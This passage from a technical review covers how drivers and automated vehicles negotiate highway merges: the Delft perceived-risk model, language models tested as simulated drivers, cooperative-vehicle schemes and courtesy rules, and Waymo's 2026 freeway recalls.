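Siebinga (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, using similar scenes from highD. Drivers differed in which maneuver they chose and in how they carried it out. Behind a slower car, for instance, a driver might change lanes or brake, and those who braked did so by different amounts. Differences that the recording doesn't capture, such as where a driver is heading, may explain some of this variation.

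### A model based on perceived risk

The Delft researchers also modelled two drivers who influence each other. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object that game-theoretic models of merging leave out communication between drivers. Their alternative, the communication-enabled interaction (CEI) framework, assumes that drivers change their plans only when the risk of a collision feels too high.

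Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, turned the framework into a detailed model of the experiment. Each simulated driver goes through the same steps:

1. **Plan.** The driver chooses one constant acceleration for the next 6 s by minimizing
$$\sum_t \left[(v_t-v_d)^2+a_t^2\right]$$
where $v_t$ is the planned speed, $v_d$ the desired speed and $a_t$ the acceleration. This favors a steady speed and gentle use of the pedals. It contains no penalty for a collision.
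2. **Communication.** Each driver communicates only by moving. The other driver sees the car's position and acceleration exactly, but its speed with some random error.
3. **Belief.** The driver predicts where the other car will be at a series of moments over the next 6 s, based on its average acceleration over the past 4 s. Each prediction is a range of positions with different probabilities. The range is wider for later moments, and also if the other car has been accelerating inconsistently.
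4. **Perceived risk.** For each moment, the driver compares the planned position with the predicted positions of the other car. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.
5. **Replanning.** If the risk rises above an upper threshold, the driver looks for a new acceleration that brings it below 80% of a lower threshold. If the risk stays below the lower threshold for 1.6 s, the driver treats the conflict as over and returns to normal driving.

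The thresholds differ between drivers. In the pair where the left driver did most to resolve the conflict, the fitted upper thresholds are 0.488 for the left driver and 0.631 for the right. If the perceived risk rises to 0.55 for both, only the left driver replans. That driver's braking then lowers the risk for both, so the right driver may never need to act.

The model accounts for traffic customs with a small adjustment to these thresholds, which gives the driver behind slightly more reason to act. Being 4 m behind at equal speed lowers the upper threshold by only 0.012, while the fitted thresholds range from 0.488 to 0.736 across the 18 drivers. In the model, personality therefore has a large effect on who acts. Position has more effect on what drivers do than on who acts, since a driver who is ahead can usually reduce the risk more easily by accelerating, and one who is behind by braking.

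The CEI model mixes discrete and continuous parts. The risk threshold and the acceleration can take any value, but the driver replans only at certain moments. Like the cooperation level $c$, the threshold determines when a driver acts, not how strongly, so seeing a driver brake only narrows the threshold to a range.

### How closely the model matches people

The model's 990 simulated trials produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the human drivers. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m in the model and 4.5 m for the human drivers. The model also reproduced the effects of projected headway and relative speed on which driver went first, although the effect of relative speed was weaker than in people. For most pairs, the model matched whether one driver or both acted to resolve the conflict.

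The model was less successful at reproducing some misunderstandings. In two of ten trials in one condition, a simulated driver accelerated, then switched to braking and came to a complete stop. By the time it braked, the other driver had started braking in response to the acceleration, so both cars were slowing and one had to stop to avoid a collision. Human drivers misunderstood each other in similar ways, but they either collided or changed speed less, and none stopped completely.

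Some of the model's agreement with human drivers follows from how the researchers built it. They made it hold a constant acceleration between plans, so triangular speed patterns were to be expected. They also chose ten parameters by hand and tuned some to the human data, which makes the similar collision totals weaker evidence for the model than they seem.

The gaps and the merging order are better evidence. The researchers estimated each driver's thresholds from only the change of speed in the first second of each trial, with the other car simulated at constant speed, yet the model reproduced much of the rest of the negotiation. A stronger test would use drivers whose data weren't used in the fitting.

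An experiment by Mohammad and colleagues shows that a model can match human drivers on some averages and still merge differently. They had two language models released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive both cars under the same 11 starting conditions. Once a second, each model received the cars' positions and speeds as text and returned a plan for accelerating or braking. Gemini's average gap was almost the same as people's, but it collided in 25% of trials. The o3 model had no collisions but left gaps more than twice as large as people did. Both produced human-like speed patterns, but neither responded to relative speed as people do.

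The standard prompt required each model to decide whether to merge first or yield, and then to plan its acceleration. Without the required decision, o3 responded to relative speed more like a human driver, but Gemini's collision rate rose to 38%. Requiring the decision therefore didn't make the simulated drivers consistently more or less realistic.

According to Mohammad and colleagues, later work has successfully extended the CEI model to more realistic merging. The version tested against the 990 trials includes neither steering nor turn signals.

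### Updating a belief only when needed

If drivers change their plans only occasionally, an automated vehicle may not need to recalculate their intentions continuously. In event-triggered inference, the vehicle keeps its current belief until an update is worthwhile, such as when the other car moves in a way that doesn't fit that belief.

Engineers have compared updating at selected moments with continuous updating at a simulated intersection without signals. The automated vehicle learned by trial and error when to update its belief about the other driver, with a penalty for each update. This cut the average computing time from 4.87 s to 2.85 s per time step without making the vehicle less safe, but 2.85 s is still much too slow for a real car. Simply updating less often made the estimates less accurate, so the timing matters.

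In situations with a high risk of collision, the collision rate was 10% without measurement errors and between about 13% and 15% with them. The vehicle updated less often when the errors were small and more often again when they were large. An unexpected reading may mean that the driver has changed plans or that the sensor is wrong, and the vehicle has to determine which before it can save effort.

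The simulated human driver in this test didn't make intermittent decisions, so the test can't show whether the method works for people who do. With a driver like those in Delft, the vehicle would mainly need to detect abrupt changes in acceleration. Several readings taken while the driver holds the pedal steady mostly reflect one decision, so the vehicle shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

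### Right of way and automated partners

Later experiments have added some of what the Delft merge left out. In the intersection experiment in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, the automated car matched the participant's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time, and the researchers varied who had the right of way. One version of the car never yielded, and it typically crossed first even when the human driver had priority. When two vehicles would arrive almost together, one that refuses to yield can therefore go first even if the other has the right of way.

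Scarì and colleagues returned to highway merging with a more realistic setup, in which participants steered and saw the road from inside the car. The cars drove at a controlled speed until the start of the merging lane, where the drivers took over. The main-lane car stayed ahead in most trials, whether its driver was a person or a computer. This would be expected if priority matters, but the researchers didn't compare different starting positions, so they can't separate the effect of priority from that of a head start.

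Participants on the ramp also merged in front of an automated main-lane car significantly less often than in front of a human-driven one. Of the 13 who noticed that some cars behaved differently, five reported taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. Seven said they became more cautious, and some of them let the other car go first. An automated vehicle whose behavior is hard to read may therefore lead some drivers to yield and others to speed up.

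## Cooperation among automated vehicles

When both cars at a merge are automated, they can send each other their planned movements by radio, so neither has to infer the other's plan from its motion. But they still need a way to decide which one yields.

The usual names for the kinds of cooperation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), and a European glossary explains them. In intent sharing, a main-lane vehicle might announce that it will slow down. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), the ramp vehicle may use this information but doesn't have to.

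In agreement-seeking cooperation, the ramp vehicle can ask the main-lane vehicle to slow down, which the main-lane vehicle accepts or refuses. As CCAM Taxonomy's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) defines it, messages can propose what another vehicle should do, whereas a shared intent covers only the sender's own plan. Either vehicle may still depart from the agreed plan, so both must drive competently whatever the other does.

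In prescriptive cooperation, vehicles follow directions. CCAM Taxonomy's *Prescriptive cooperation* mentions transportation authorities as a possible source of these.

### Announcing an intention

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, simulated a main-lane vehicle that announces one of four intents (keep its speed, change lanes to the left, speed up or slow down) and follows it for the whole encounter. The ramp vehicle learns by trial and error, with rewards for merging quickly and safely and a penalty for crashing. Four simulated human drivers are also on the highway.

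The announcement doesn't include the timing of the lane change. A vehicle that intends to change lanes does so at 220, 250 or 280 m along the road, and the merging zone runs from 230 to 310 m. In one of the learned policies, the ramp vehicle waited until 280 m, by which point the lane was certain to be free.

Mahajan and Zhang trained the ramp vehicle five times with the announcements and five times without. Ranges in the table cover the different positions at which the main-lane vehicle might act.

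| Main-lane vehicle's intent | Reward, intent shared | Reward, intent not shared | Training runs that crashed, intent not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 2.73 | 1.42 | 1 of 5 |
| Change lanes | 3.48 to 3.62 | 2.70 to 3.14 | None |
| Speed up | 2.77 to 3.15 | 2.59 to 2.85 | None |
| Slow down | 2.74 to 2.96 | −0.12 to 1.49 | 1 or 2 of 5 |

None of the runs with announcements crashed, but with only five runs, a single crash changes the average a lot. For a main-lane vehicle that keeps its speed, the average without announcements is what would result if four runs scored about 2.7, the same as with announcements, and the fifth crashed and scored about −3.7. Most of the difference for a vehicle that slows down also seems to come from crashes. The best evidence that announcements improve the merge itself is the lane-change case, where no run crashed and the reward was still clearly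 higher with announcements.

The ramp vehicle without announcements was also a weak baseline because, like the one trained by Bouton and colleagues, it had no memory and so couldn't detect that a car had begun to slow. A vehicle that estimated the other car's intention from its recent movements might have gained some of the same benefit without messages.

The simulation assigned the main-lane vehicle's intent at random, so the vehicle did not choose to be courteous. Mahajan and Zhang leave the choice of intent to future work, but their rewards suggest that a courteous vehicle should change lanes, which helped the ramp vehicle most. When the main-lane vehicle slowed down at the last of the three positions, the ramp vehicle's reward was 2.74, almost the same as the 2.73 it received when the main-lane vehicle did nothing.

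### Agreeing on who goes first

Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *Driver Behavior-Aware Cooperative Ramp Merging for Intelligent Vehicles*, let two connected vehicles choose the order together. Each vehicle calculates what it would cost to lead and what it would cost to follow:

$$J = \alpha_1 J_{\text{risk}} + \alpha_2 J_{\text{mobility}} + \alpha_3 J_{\text{comfort}}$$

The three weights add up to 1. For the ramp vehicle, the risk also depends on how close it is to the end of the merging area. The vehicles exchange their costs and pick the order with the lower total. After that, merging becomes a car-following problem.

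Here is an example with invented costs.

| | Cost of leading | Cost of following |
|---|---|---|
| Main-lane vehicle | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ramp vehicle | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 if the main-lane vehicle leads and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 if the ramp vehicle leads, so the ramp vehicle goes first. A vehicle that gets no reply to its messages picks the role with the lower value for itself. If both vehicles did this, both would try to lead.

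In a typical simulated merge, two cooperating vehicles resolved the conflict in 2.86 s, compared with 5.26 s in a noncooperative game. Liao and colleagues also report that average traffic speed rose by up to 210% and fuel consumption fell by up to 53.9% across tests with several levels of congestion and several proportions of connected automated vehicles. These gains are relative to the simulator's standard driving model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from negotiating.

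The method also relies on honest reports. If the main-lane vehicle reported a penalty of 0.7 for following when the true figure was 0.3, the total with the ramp vehicle leading would be 0.9, and the main-lane vehicle would go first. A manufacturer whose cars slightly overstated their penalties would save its customers time but leave everyone else worse off. Even honest manufacturers would need to agree on how to weigh a second of delay against sharp braking.

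### A common coordinator

A coordinator can make the decision instead of the vehicles. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed by roadside equipment and gives a procedure for testing it in simulation and on test tracks.

The coordinator first has to set the merging order, which is a discrete choice. If cars can't overtake within their own lane, five main-lane cars and five ramp cars can merge in 252 different orders, and ten of each in 184,756. One system that Liao and colleagues review chooses the order with a cooperative game and groups the vehicles into platoons. It then uses optimal control, a mathematical method for finding the best way to control a system over time.

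With the order fixed, the coordinator gives each car an arrival time and computes a continuous speed profile. Suppose a main-lane vehicle and a ramp vehicle both travel at 25 m/s and would reach the merge point together. The coordinator sends the ramp vehicle first and has the main-lane vehicle arrive 1.5 s later, which means dropping back by $D$ = 37.5 m. If the main-lane vehicle also has to be back at 25 m/s when it arrives, the profile with the least total squared acceleration is

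$$a(t) = -\frac{6D}{T^2}\left(1-\frac{2t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the time until its new arrival. The vehicle brakes hardest at the start, gradually eases off, and then accelerates until it has regained its speed.

If the coordinator decides when the cars are 10 s from the merge point, $T$ is 11.5 s and the hardest braking is 1.7 m/s². If it decides when they are 4 s away, $T$ is 5.5 s and the hardest braking is 7.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The coordinator's main advantage is therefore that it can settle the order early, on many ramps before the drivers could see each other.

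Liao and colleagues object that most of these studies assume every vehicle is connected and automated. A single human driver can disrupt the schedule, for instance by moving into the 37.5 m gap that the main-lane vehicle has just opened for another vehicle.

### Rewarding vehicles for helping others

Another approach is to reward vehicles for other cars' success and let them learn how to help. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, train automated vehicles in the main lane with the reward

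$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi + \big(R_{\text{automated}}\sin\theta + R_{\text{human}}\cos\theta\big)\sin\varphi$$

where φ is the vehicle's social value orientation and θ divides its concern between other automated vehicles and human drivers. The researchers call concern for automated vehicles "cooperation" and concern for human drivers "sympathy". With both angles at 45°, the vehicle gives its own performance a weight of 0.71 and each of the two groups a weight of 0.5. Human drivers who are close by count for more than distant ones, and there is a bonus when the ramp car merges successfully.

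The main lane holds a mix of automated vehicles, which all have the same φ, and simulated human drivers, whose φ varies. The ramp car may be either automated or human-driven. The automated vehicles share their observations but not their planned actions. Toghi and colleagues trained them for 15,000 simulated episodes and tested them on 2,000 new ones with a wider range of starting conditions.

The study compared egoistic vehicles with two other types: those programmed to consider only other automated vehicles' interests, and those programmed to consider the interests of both automated and human-driven vehicles. It reports that altruistic vehicles led to more successful merges, better traffic flow and greater safety than egoistic ones. The best value of φ, which sets how selfish or selfless a vehicle is, fell between the two extremes, as in the lane-swapping experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

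This comparison favors the altruistic vehicles in two ways. They are rewarded when the ramp car merges, which is one of the outcomes that Toghi and colleagues measure, while egoistic main-lane vehicles are not. The researchers also designed the scenario so that the ramp car can merge safely only if all the automated vehicles work together, and they excluded starting positions where it could merge easily without help. The results therefore show that automated vehicles can learn to help when a safe merge depends on it, but not how often that happens.

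Automated vehicles sometimes help a car merge by managing the drivers around them. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) describes a merge in which one automated vehicle slows down and holds back the drivers behind it, who have no choice and may not be able to see the ramp car. Two automated vehicles ahead of it speed up, which opens a gap for the ramp car.

The simulated humans follow the IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes, and these rules stay the same throughout training, so the drivers can't exploit the helpers or punish them. A simulated driver might happen to take a gap that a helper opened for someone else, but it can't learn that automated vehicles usually give way and start cutting in front of them. A driver stuck behind a slowing helper also won't tailgate it in anger.

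Real drivers might do both, and the hurried drivers in the study by Trende and colleagues already seemed to take advantage of automated vehicles. Toghi and colleagues criticize human-driver models developed without automated vehicles, because people tend to act differently around such vehicles. But the rules in their own simulator are models of this type.

The automated vehicles don't exploit each other, since they all use the same learned policy. If another company's vehicles were designed to optimize only their own travel, they could accept every gap that others open and never open one themselves. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) warns that a human driver may well be egoistic; the same could be true of a competitor's software.

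### Five rules for making room

Reducing total delay can be unfair even when each decision looks sensible. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a work zone with one lane closed, where minimizing total travel time may require cars in the open lane to yield repeatedly to cars from the closed lane. Suppose each merge delays an open-lane car by 3 s and saves a closed-lane car 5 s. After 100 merges, total delay is 200 s lower, but cars in the open lane have lost 300 s without compensation.

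In Jiang and colleagues' courtesy framework, all vehicles are automated and connected. A vehicle that needs more room sends a request to the vehicle behind the gap, which considers each request separately and decides according to one of five rules. Let $v_m$ and $v_r$ be the speeds of the main-lane vehicle and the merging vehicle before the lane change, and $v_m'$ and $v_r'$ their speeds after it. The limit $L$ is a courtesy level between 0 and 1 multiplied by the vehicle's maximum speed.

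In the example, the main-lane vehicle would slow from 20 to 11 m/s, and the merging vehicle would speed up from 5 to 11 m/s. $L$ is 7 m/s, and the average speed of all traffic is 15 m/s.

| Rule | The main-lane vehicle yields if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | $v_m - v_m' \le L$ | Refuses, since 9 is above 7 |
| Altruism | $v_r' - v_r \le L$ | Yields, since 6 is below 7 |
| Local utilitarianism | $(v_m'-v_m)+(v_r'-v_r) \ge 0$ | Refuses, since the sum is −3 |
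| Local maximin | $\min(v_m',v_r') \ge \min(v_m,v_r)$ | Yields, since the lower speed rises from 5 to 11 |
| Local egalitarianism | The two speeds' squared distances from the average don't increase in total | Yields, since the total falls from 125 to 32 |

The altruism rule is strange because it makes a main-lane vehicle refuse to help when the merging vehicle would gain the most. For example, the main-lane vehicle would help if the merging vehicle gained 6 m/s but refuse if it gained 8 m/s, because that gain is above the limit. This isn't what people usually mean by altruism, so the rule's poor results in the tests are weak evidence against real altruism.

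The researchers simulated a highway with a work zone and three stretches where cars join and leave. They ran each rule ten times in light, moderate and heavy traffic, simulating an hour each time. They also varied the courtesy level for egoism and altruism.

Average speed generally rose with the courtesy level. As the level rose, yielding vehicles drove more slowly in light traffic but faster in heavy traffic. Courtesy can thus benefit the vehicles that yield, probably because it keeps traffic moving on the whole road.

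To measure safety, Jiang and colleagues calculated how hard the main-lane vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision when the other vehicle moved over:

$$\text{required braking} = \frac{(v_r - v_m)^2}{2s}$$

where $s$ is the distance between them. If the merging vehicle is 4 m/s slower and 10 m ahead, the required braking is 0.8 m/s². Under egoism and altruism, this figure was highest at a courtesy level of 0.04, not at zero. It fell below 0.5 m/s² at a level of about 0.1 in moderate traffic and 0.2 in heavy traffic. Very slight courtesy was therefore more dangerous than none. A possible reason is that it lets a few vehicles merge while they are still moving much more slowly than the traffic they join.

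Vehicles with different courtesy levels did worse than vehicles that all had the same average level. In one or two of every ten runs with mixed levels, merging vehicles averaged less than 5 m/s and no vehicle yielded. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few very uncooperative vehicles let a queue build up, after which even the courteous ones have too much to lose by yielding. Manufacturers would probably choose different levels, so this result matters for real roads. The mix used is less realistic, since it comes from a survey of 182 people about whether an automated vehicle should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. People's answers may be only weakly related to how readily they would brake for a car on a ramp.

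Of the three rules that don't need a courtesy level, local utilitarianism was best for speed, safety and fairness. Local egalitarianism did badly in heavy traffic, even on fairness. For example, if the main lane moves at 8 m/s, a ramp vehicle moves at 2 m/s, and the average speed is 4 m/s, letting the ramp vehicle join at 8 m/s would raise the sum of squared differences from the average from 20 to 32. The rule therefore blocks the merge, even if it would slow no one. Congestion then gets worse, the average speed falls, and the rule blocks merges even more often.

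Jiang and colleagues measure fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and grows with inequality. One version compares all speeds. The other compares the average speeds of vehicles that are yielding, vehicles that are trying to merge, and everyone else:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3}|V_k - V_l|}{2\cdot 3^2\,\bar V}$$

where $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are the three averages and $\bar V$ is their mean. Averages of 15, 10 and 20 m/s give a coefficient of about 0.15.

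Neither version records who yielded, so a road where the same lane always gives way can get the same score as one where the lanes take turns. The good result for local utilitarianism therefore doesn't answer the complaint of drivers in the open lane. Each decision under that rule is based only on two vehicles, without regard to what happened before.

Jiang and colleagues propose letting vehicles earn credits for yielding and spend them later. This would help a commuter who yields at one ramp and needs room at the next. But a vehicle could also slow down on purpose to sell the large gap in front of it. They suggest charging such a vehicle for the delay it causes, but admit this wouldn't be easy.

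### Who pays for a courteous stop

A driver who makes room for a merging car also delays the cars behind. Suppose a main-lane car loses 5 s by letting someone in. Cars follow it at intervals of 2.5 s, and the shortest interval their drivers accept is 1.7 s. Each gap can shrink by 0.8 s, so the first follower loses 4.2 s, the next 3.4 s, and so on. Six followers lose about 13 s in total. If the cars were 1.9 s apart, each gap could shrink by only 0.2 s, and 24 followers would lose a total of 60 s. The driver who makes room loses 5 s in both cases and may never notice the extra delay behind.

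Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, analyze a related cost, which arises when a ramp car merges at a lower speed than the main lane. The cars behind slow down, and a queue spreads backward until the ramp car has caught up with the traffic. In the car-following model they use, the time between two cars passing a point is

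$$h = \tau + \frac{d}{v}$$

where $\tau$ is a reaction time, $d$ is a distance the driver keeps at any speed, and $v$ is the speed. With a $\tau$ of 1.4 s and a $d$ of 8 m, cars pass every 1.72 s at 25 m/s and every 2.2 s at 10 m/s. The lane's capacity drops from about 2,090 to 1,640 cars an hour, so everyone arriving later waits longer too.

A ramp car that merges early is usually slower and disturbs more of the cars behind. If it waits until it reaches main-lane speed, it may disturb nobody but risks running out of road before it finds a gap. A main-lane driver who brakes sharply to let a slow ramp car in at once may therefore be less helpful overall than one who keeps going and leaves room farther along.

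Jiang and colleagues leave the followers out of their rules because, they say, effects beyond the two vehicles are very hard to calculate. But their simulation included the followers, and local utilitarianism still produced the highest average speed. Considering only two cars may be good enough much of the time, though every car in the simulation was automated and connected, and could react to the merge more smoothly than human drivers would.

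### Automated vehicles on real freeways

Driverless cars in commercial service have carried passengers on American freeways, but their operators have published little about how they merge. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It cites millions of miles of freeway driving and "skillfully handling highway dynamics", but doesn't mention merging or making room for others. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that the company prepared for complex merging on closed courses and in simulation. Neither gives a measured result, such as how often other drivers had to brake for a merging Waymo.

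*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, covers Waymo's recall of the software in 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Six had passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven had driven between cones in the Bay Area on May 18. The stated causes are that the vehicles failed to recognize the construction zone and gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

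The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area vehicles as saying that the Waymo "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". This is one person's impression, and the recall report doesn't list merging as a defect.

The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and a further recall of over 4,400 vehicles. After another three vehicles entered a closure on Highway 101, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11 (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions near the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

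Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets as well. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) describes this as the second such pause. The pause was still in force at the end of November.

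The California order also cites a vehicle that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow all the traffic behind them. A traffic break is about the simplest form of central coordination on a highway, and it works only if every vehicle recognizes and obeys the instruction.

These incidents don't show how well the vehicles merge. Recall reports cover safety defects, so a vehicle that regularly made main-lane drivers brake, or left ramp drivers without room, might never appear in one.
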